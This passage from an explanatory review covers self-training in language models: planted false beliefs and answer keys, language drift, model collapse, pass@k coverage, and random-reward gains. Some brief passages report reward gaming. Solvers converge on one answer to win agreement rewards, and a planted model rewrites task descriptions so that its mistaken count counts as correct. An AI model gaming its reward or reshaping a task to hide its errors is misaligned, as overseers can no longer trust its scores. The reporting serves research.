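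Running a program to get the answer key works well when the question is only about what the program does. Python rounds ties to the nearest even number, so 54.5 becomes 54. The original model answered questions about such ties incorrectly in about 61% of samples. After three rounds of training with answer keys from running the programs, the error rate fell to 4% in both training runs. In a control that never trained on such cases, it fell to 37% in one run and 56% in the other.

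### Three conditions for a correction

Chauhan and colleagues identify three conditions for a loop to correct a false belief directly:

1. The model has to write a task on which the belief gives a wrong answer.
2. The answer key has to differ from that wrong answer, and it has to be right if training is to move the model toward the truth.
3. The solver has to give the right answer at least occasionally, because it learns only from its own successful attempts.

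The last condition can block a correction even with a good answer key. The researchers also planted the belief that counting starts at zero, so that "the third smallest" means the fourth. The models gave the mistaken answer in at least 99% of samples. If the solver is right with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that a task enters the training data is

$$1-(1-p)^8-p^8$$

This is 34% when $p$ is 5%, but only 8% when $p$ is 1% and 0.8% when it is 0.1%. In one run, the answer key from the unplanted model was right on 395 of the 428 counting tasks checked in the first round, yet six rounds of training lowered the share of mistaken answers only from 100% to 96%.

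Meeting the three conditions doesn't determine how fast a belief changes. In a related run, the counting error fell to 61% after six rounds, and it started falling after the model had trained on only eight counting tasks. The researchers don't know why. In the four main runs, the number of useful "at most" tasks in the first round also didn't predict how fast that error would shrink. The run with the fewest, nine, improved the fastest.

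### Corrections that cause new errors

As the models learned to count numbers equal to the limit, they also began to count numbers above it. If the prices are 4, 7 and 9, two of them are at most 8, but the corrected models often answered three. The old belief still gives the right answer here because no price is exactly 8. After three rounds with the good answer key, between 18% and 38% of answers to such questions were too high, compared with at most 7% before training.

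The training tasks may explain this. Only 4 of the 10,924 tasks about "at most" used a list that didn't contain the limit. On all the others, counting everything up to the limit gives the same result as counting everything up to the nearest number at or above it, so the model had almost no data from which to learn which rule was right. Of the 840 solutions that the researchers could analyse, 11% also contained the new error, listing a number above the limit, but still ended with the right count.

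Testing only on questions that the old belief got wrong would not have revealed the problem. In the six-round run, the model reached 88% on those questions, while the number of neighbouring questions for which its most likely answer was correct fell from 37 to 23 out of 50.

The obvious remedy is to train on lists that don't contain the limit. The researchers asked the planted model for such tasks, but it wrote none in the 2,061 attempts they could check. It often put the request into the description instead, for example by adding that "the cap itself does not count", which makes the mistaken count correct. The unplanted model wrote a suitable list in 27% of its tasks, but it also changed some of the descriptions. It is still unknown whether training on suitable tasks would remove the new error.

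The good answer key is also hard to get in practice. Chauhan and colleagues knew which belief was false and had a copy of the model in which it hadn't been planted, but someone training a new system has neither advantage. Even the copy without the planted belief sometimes started counting at zero, which affected between 5% and 34% of the counting tasks. A model from a different family might make fewer of the same mistakes, but they didn't test one.

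### Language that drifts

Two models that train together can also change what words mean. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained two agents to divide books, hats and balls by chatting in English. Each agent had private values for the items. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations and then used reinforcement learning to get more points.

When both agents kept learning, their messages moved away from human language, though the paper reports this in a single sentence without measurements. To prevent this, the researchers kept one agent fixed and made one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. The learning agent then beat the fixed one by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2. With people it averaged 4.3 points, less than the 4.7 of an agent that had only imitated human negotiations, partly because fewer of its conversations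 ended in a deal. As in Diplomacy, an agent's results against a copy of itself were a poor predictor of how well it would do with people.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured the drift with a translation game. One network translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. Training rewarded the first network only for the quality of the German. The researchers scored both the English and the German with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference.

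| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| First network fixed | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained, no reward for the English | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With a reward for fluent English | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| With rewards for fluent English and for matching an image | 26.2 | 27.9 |

The English got much worse while the German improved. The first network could change the English freely as long as the other one learned to understand it. The reward for fluent English was

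$$R = \log p(\text{German}\mid\text{English}) + \beta\,\log p(\text{English})$$

where a separate language model supplies the last probability and $\beta$ sets its weight. But fluent English can still mean something else, so Lee and colleagues also rewarded sentences that matched a picture of the scene. The better German scores suggest that natural English also helped the two networks work together.

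In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeated the game with a different training method. Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. In the new method, a copy of the first network practises the game for a while, the original briefly imitates the copy's English, and the cycle repeats. Brief imitation tends to pass on regular patterns and leave out oddities. The new method raised the German score by 12.6 points and preserved the English. When the researchers stopped the cycle partway and returned to ordinary training, the English quickly got worse while the task score kept rising.

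A model's language can drift even without a second agent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning while training on a fixed set of problems. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested for such drift in three models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics. They compared imitation of written solutions with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they showed other models part of it, without the question, and had them guess the answer it led to.

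The reasoning that the Llama and Gemma models learned by reinforcement learning was harder to follow, but for Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift appears when a model has to find a new way to solve a task. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and it gained a lot just from learning to stop after its answer. With only three models, other differences between them could also explain the result.

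They also prove that any limit on drift caps the reward a model can reach. But their measure of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning, so a model that reasoned in plain English and always gave the same correct answer would count as having drifted infinitely far. The proof therefore doesn't show that better reasoning has to be harder to read.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is a gradual loss of quality over generations of models, each trained on text or images from the one before. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a growing loss of information about the real data. Suppose one story in a thousand mentions a lighthouse. A model that learns this proportion exactly and then writes 1,000 stories has a 37% chance of never mentioning one. If that happens, a new model trained only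 on those stories could not learn about lighthouses.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether model collapse happens when the original data remain available. They trained small language models on short children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The error on the original kind of story rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

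A larger training set doesn't explain the difference, because purely machine-written collections that grew at the same rate still led to rising error, though more slowly. A simple case shows why. Suppose each model fits a straight line to noisy data, and the first fit adds one unit of squared error. After $n$ generations the total is roughly

$$n \quad\text{(replace)}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i} \quad\text{(replace, but grow)}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \quad\text{(keep everything)}$$

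When each generation trains on all the data so far, the newest data make up $1/i$ of the training set in generation $i$, so their noise shifts the line by about $1/i$ as much and adds about $1/i^2$ as much squared error. After ten generations, the three totals are 10, 2.9 and 1.5. The first two grow without limit, while the last never exceeds 1.65.

Keeping the original data therefore seems to prevent collapse in these language models, but the evidence covers fewer cases than the argument does. The models had at most 125 million weights, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. In a test on images of faces, the error still rose slowly when the researchers kept all the data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

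These experiments also used unselected output. Most loops in earlier sections keep only answers that pass a check, which can add information but can also preserve mistakes. Yu and colleagues report this kind of limit for models trained on answers that had no reliable key to check them against. Over three rounds, the average scores of two mathematics models rose from 37.1% to 40.3% and from 45.3% to 50.6%, then barely improved or fell. The researchers attribute this to wrong answers accumulating in the training data. Keeping old data to protect rare content also retains these errors.

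### Small models and narrow tasks

Both main 2026 experiments used the same 4-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks. The negotiation and translation experiments used small networks of an older type. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play studies and found that most deal with tasks whose answers a program can check, so there is much less evidence about writing or scientific work.

These limits affect the numbers more than the mechanisms. A larger model might tolerate a filter that lets through more wrong answers, make fewer systematic errors or drift more slowly. But whatever the model's size, an answer key that repeats its mistake can't correct that mistake, and a reward for agreement always favours a solver that gives one answer to everything. It is less certain how often large models fail in these ways in practice, since their first answers are right more often and their developers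 can use better checks. The remedies are also less certain than the failures, because most of them come from a single study.

| Failure | Visible sign | Likely cause | Tested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on wrong answers | Agreement rises while accuracy falls | The reward depends only on agreement | A strict task filter, in runs of up to 700 updates |
| Ambiguous tasks | Accuracy falls although the reward uses real outputs | Programs with no fixed output enter the training data | The same filter |
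| Entropy collapse | Repeated attempts become nearly identical | Training keeps reinforcing the same choices | A fixed proposer slowed it in one model |
| Repetitive tasks | New wording but few new types of question | A few templates earn the proposer its reward | Forbidding random words, with clear gains only in the larger model |
| Inherited false belief | The answer key repeats the model's mistake | The model writes both the task and the key | A key from a model without the belief |
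| Belief held too firmly | Almost no tasks about it enter training | The solver never finds the right answer | None |
| New errors after a correction | Mistakes on neighbouring questions | The training tasks fit more than one rule | None |
| Language drift | The task score rises as the language gets worse | The reward ignores the wording | Human examples, rewards for fluency and meaning, or repeated brief imitation |
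| Model collapse | Rare content disappears and error on real data rises | Machine-made data replace the original data | Keeping the original data and adding to them |

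## Whether the gains are new abilities, and what frontier systems show

When a model's scores rise after self-training, it may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may just be more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. To tell which, researchers give the original model many attempts at each problem and see whether it catches up with the trained model.

### The coverage test

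A model's coverage, or pass@k for a large k, is the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes answers the starting model could already produce more likely, that model should catch up with the trained one as k grows, but it should stay behind if training adds new abilities.

Training can also make a model lose correct answers it could produce before, and then the starting model overtakes it. Suppose a test has two groups of problems of equal size, and within each group, a given model is equally likely to solve every problem.

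| Model | Chance per attempt, first group | Chance per attempt, second group | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Trained model | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model looks much better. With four, the starting model is slightly ahead. With 100, the starting model solves nearly all the problems, while the trained model never solves any in the second group. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting pass@1 and pass@256 together.

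To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers usually draw a larger number of answers $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and calculate

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. For example, if one of four answers is right, two picks miss it half the time, so pass@2 is 0.5.

### Evidence that training mostly makes known answers likelier

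In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models generally overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

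The researchers also followed Qwen2.5-7B while it trained on 2,000 competition problems.

| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 updates, coverage had fallen by less than a point, which could easily be chance. On another test, MATH-500, it had risen by a point. The steady decline afterwards is better evidence that long training of this kind narrows what a model can solve. Most of the later improvement in pass@1 was limited to the training problems.

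Individual problems show the same pattern. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that when a small Qwen model always took its most likely next token, it got 29 school mathematics problems right only after training, but that the starting model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts.

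Yue and colleagues suggest two reasons why language models differ from AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving from random play. A piece of text can continue in vastly more ways than a game of Go, so a model that started with random text would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to what it already tends to write. Attempts that stray further are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. The explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't test it directly.

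They did find that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions had much higher coverage than its starting model, so model size alone doesn't explain the limit they observed.

The loss of coverage may also depend on the training algorithm. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which make small random changes to a model's weights, test the altered copies, and move the weights toward the changes that scored well. After training on school mathematics, the GRPO models had lower coverage than their starting models at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised average coverage but improved pass@1 less than GRPO did.

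### Evidence of new abilities

One possible objection is that most training runs are too short. In 2025, Liu, Diao and colleagues introduced ProRL, a method that extends reinforcement learning to thousands of updates. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes it as evidence that reasoning can keep improving for that long. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), the ProRL team argues that the trained model can solve some problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling.

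A test of a later version, ProRL v2, found a less impressive source for its gains. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) divides an improvement in pass@1 into three parts:

- *Finishing* is the gain from completing more answers within the token limit.
- *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often once an answer is complete.
- *Reach* is the gain on problems that the starting model completed eight times and always got wrong, minus what the starting model scores on problems that the trained model always got wrong.

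When responses were limited to about 8,000 tokens, as in its training, ProRL v2's whole gain on physics problems came from finishing more of its answers within the limit. This result provides little evidence about other kinds of task.

Yang compared 20 trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Of 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, just five held up after further sampling and a reading of the solutions. All the starting models had already learned to reason at length, so these results may not apply to models that haven't.

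The token limit can greatly affect scores. On one selection of problems, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. When the limit is short, a model that only gives shorter answers can therefore appear to reason better.

Other experiments found clearer gains in coverage where the starting model rarely succeeded. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on mathematics. On many tests its pass@1 rose while its coverage at 1,024 attempts fell. But on a puzzle task called BoxNet, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage from 34.0% to 51.0%.

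Greater coverage doesn't prove that a model has learned a new method. Suppose training raises the chance that a model successfully uses a rare method from 1 in 10,000 per attempt to 1 in 100. The chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts then rises from about 10% to almost 100%, although the model could already use the method. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen or narrow coverage.

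They also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question from each model. The average number of different strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's answers. In one programming question, all 16 of the starting model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the starting model could never have written that search.

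Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this difficulty with an artificial language in which they could classify every step. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for expanding and shortening strings of letters. The model then had to reduce a long string to one letter, and it was rewarded only if that letter was right. On harder problems, applying the rules one at a time takes more than the 256 tokens allowed, so the model needs shortcuts. For example, if "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", a valid shortcut goes from "bae" straight to "a".

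Even with 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved only 17.5% of 80 such problems and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. The model first got better at single rules, then began to combine them, and later reused the shortcuts it had found.

Training only on the model's own successful answers, as in STaR, improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. The model learned to copy every step of a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened not to matter. GRPO also uses failed answers, so it makes steps less likely if they are more common in failed answers than in successful ones.

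This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce procedures that the starting model almost never used. Each shortcut still combines rules the model had already learned, and the language is much simpler than ordinary mathematics. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, which learned shortcuts for simplifying logical circuits.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues raised coverage with some help from a teacher model. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, so the researchers picked problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They trained the model on a few worked solutions to these problems from the teacher, then continued with reinforcement learning. They did this three times.

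Across five models and three mathematics tests, the new method raised coverage at 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, but individual results ranged from a loss of 18.2 points to a gain of 24.4. Models trained with the new method solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed, but failed 38 that the starting models had solved, for a net gain of 188. Some changes in both directions must be due to chance, so the net gain is more informative than the 226.

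Each round used only 20 to 43 worked solutions, but they came from another model. The experiment shows that a model can extend its coverage with a little outside guidance, but does not show that it can do so alone. Self-Guided Self-Play comes closer to showing this, since its solver proved some theorems that plain reinforcement learning had left unsolved.

The starting model's ability seems to explain much of the disagreement. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training mainly improves the selection of answers on tasks the model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the edge of its ability. Model size may matter too. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained 7-billion-weight model solved fewer AIME problems than its starting model when both were allowed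 many attempts per problem, while a trained 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts tested. On logic puzzles that were probably rare in the pretraining text, training increased the share of puzzles that models of both sizes could solve when allowed many attempts.

### Objections to the coverage test

A model can get the right answer by luck if it has enough attempts. Each AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high pass@1024 may therefore be weak evidence of reasoning.

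Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. The starting model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such school mathematics problems, and to five of the six difficult AIME problems that they could judge. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

Another objection is that one right answer in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise it. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring with 2 to 32 attempts, where the result depends less on repeated guessing. But the objection is much weaker in formal mathematics, where a proof checker can find the one correct proof among thousands of attempts.

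*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes asking how many problems a model solves with at least a given success rate $\tau$, a measure called Cover@$\tau$. The two measures are related by

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 \text{Cover@}\tau \; k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau$$

The weight $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ moves toward low success rates as $k$ grows. At $k=100$, its mean is a success rate of about 1%. In the example with two groups, the starting model covers all the problems at $\tau=0.01$, half at $\tau=0.1$ and none at $\tau=0.6$. The trained model covers half at all three, so which model looks better depends on how much reliability a user needs.

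The test also can't distinguish an absent solution from an extremely rare one. With an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof. Coverage is therefore a practical measure of what a model can find in a given number of attempts, and it doesn't show whether the model has an ability in some absolute sense.

### Random rewards and Qwen models

A model's scores can rise without it learning from the answers it got right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answers. Similar rewards often produced no gain in Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

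Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's limit on how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, but the lower limit of 0.72 can stop it from falling. Random rewards push equally often in both directions, so on balance a token that is already likely becomes more likely. Qwen2.5-Math already wrote code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, and after training with uninformative rewards it did so in more than 90%. Writing code seems to have helped it, even though it didn't run the code.

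*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes two competing explanations for the gains from random rewards. The first is that the model had seen the test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model. The second explanation is that stronger models benefit more, and that the bias from GRPO's clipping is too small to matter.

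*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the first explanation with newly generated calculations that the model can't have memorised. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, while random rewards gave unstable results and reversed rewards quickly made it worse. But Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can also help where the model hasn't seen the test. Memorisation is probably part of the cause but may not be all of it.

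*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to look for abilities that a model has but doesn't readily use. In one experiment, an OLMo 2 model was trained on meaningless strings of tokens with random rewards. The results differed greatly depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Neither the string nor the reward contained any mathematics to learn, so the instruction must have brought out something the model could already do.

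Some reported gains may also be inflated because the starting models' scores were reported too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models and found discrepancies. They argue that a real improvement in reasoning should at least beat what the starting model achieves with a few examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

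This affects much of the evidence on self-training. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model. For example, TTRL's gains on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model that improved with random rewards. Absolute Zero and SPIRAL also improved Llama models much less than Qwen base models, though this may be because the Llama models had less ability to build on.

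Self-training may still be useful on Qwen models despite these findings, but an experiment on them is more convincing if it includes random rewards as a control, a second family of models, and questions written after the model's release. Without these, a higher score may show only that training brought out something the model had already learned.

### Open mathematical problems solved in 2026

The experiments above mostly used small models on problems with known answers, but in 2026 much larger models solved open problems. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model produced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The thezvi blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's announcement.

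| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | New upper limits on how densely equal spheres can fill space in high dimensions |
| Binary and spherical codes | Exponentially better limits on the size of a code whose words must differ by a certain amount |
| Non-sofic groups | A proof that they exist, which answers a central question in group theory |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | A disproof of the claim that an associated algebra uniquely determines certain groups |
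| Arithmetic circuits | New lower limits on the work needed to compute the permanent, a function of a table of numbers |
| Quantum parallel repetition | An exponential repetition theorem for all two-player quantum games |
| Closest vector problem | A proof that even rough approximations are hard to find, which is relevant to cryptography |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it |
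| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | A faster-than-exponential lower limit for triangles, which resolves Erdős problem 183 |
| Extremal graph theory | Results that resolve Erdős problems 146 and 180 |

People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then wrote each argument in Lean so that a computer could check it. At the prices of Sol, another OpenAI model, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. This excludes the cost of developing the model and of its failed attempts at other problems.

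OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the model had also tried other major problems without success, but that the company hadn't spent much on each one.

Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models can't have memorised the solutions. This makes the results much stronger evidence of new reasoning than a higher score on an old test. But they don't show whether reinforcement learning created the ability or made it easier to use. Testing that would require giving the same problems to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, with many attempts at each.

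The blog reports that two other models, Sol and Anthropic's Fable, later also proved in ordinary chat sessions that non-sofic groups exist. So at least some of the ability wasn't unique to Astra, and nobody had asked those models the right question. But the later proofs may have been easier to find, because knowing that a problem has a solution helps in deciding where to look.

### What these results say about self-play

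OpenAI's announcement details how people used a finished model. It doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from human text, human problems with checked answers, or problems that models wrote. The ten results are evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but not of how much self-play contributed.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from its own solutions to human-written problems, while AlphaProof also practised on variants of such problems written by a language model. But AlphaProof also depended on human mathematics and a proof checker, so to measure the effect of the model-written problems, researchers would have to train the same model with and without them, using equal amounts of computation.

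The mathematical results also come from a field where a computer can check the work. They are much weaker evidence about writing or advice, where training has no equally reliable reward, whether people or models write the problems.
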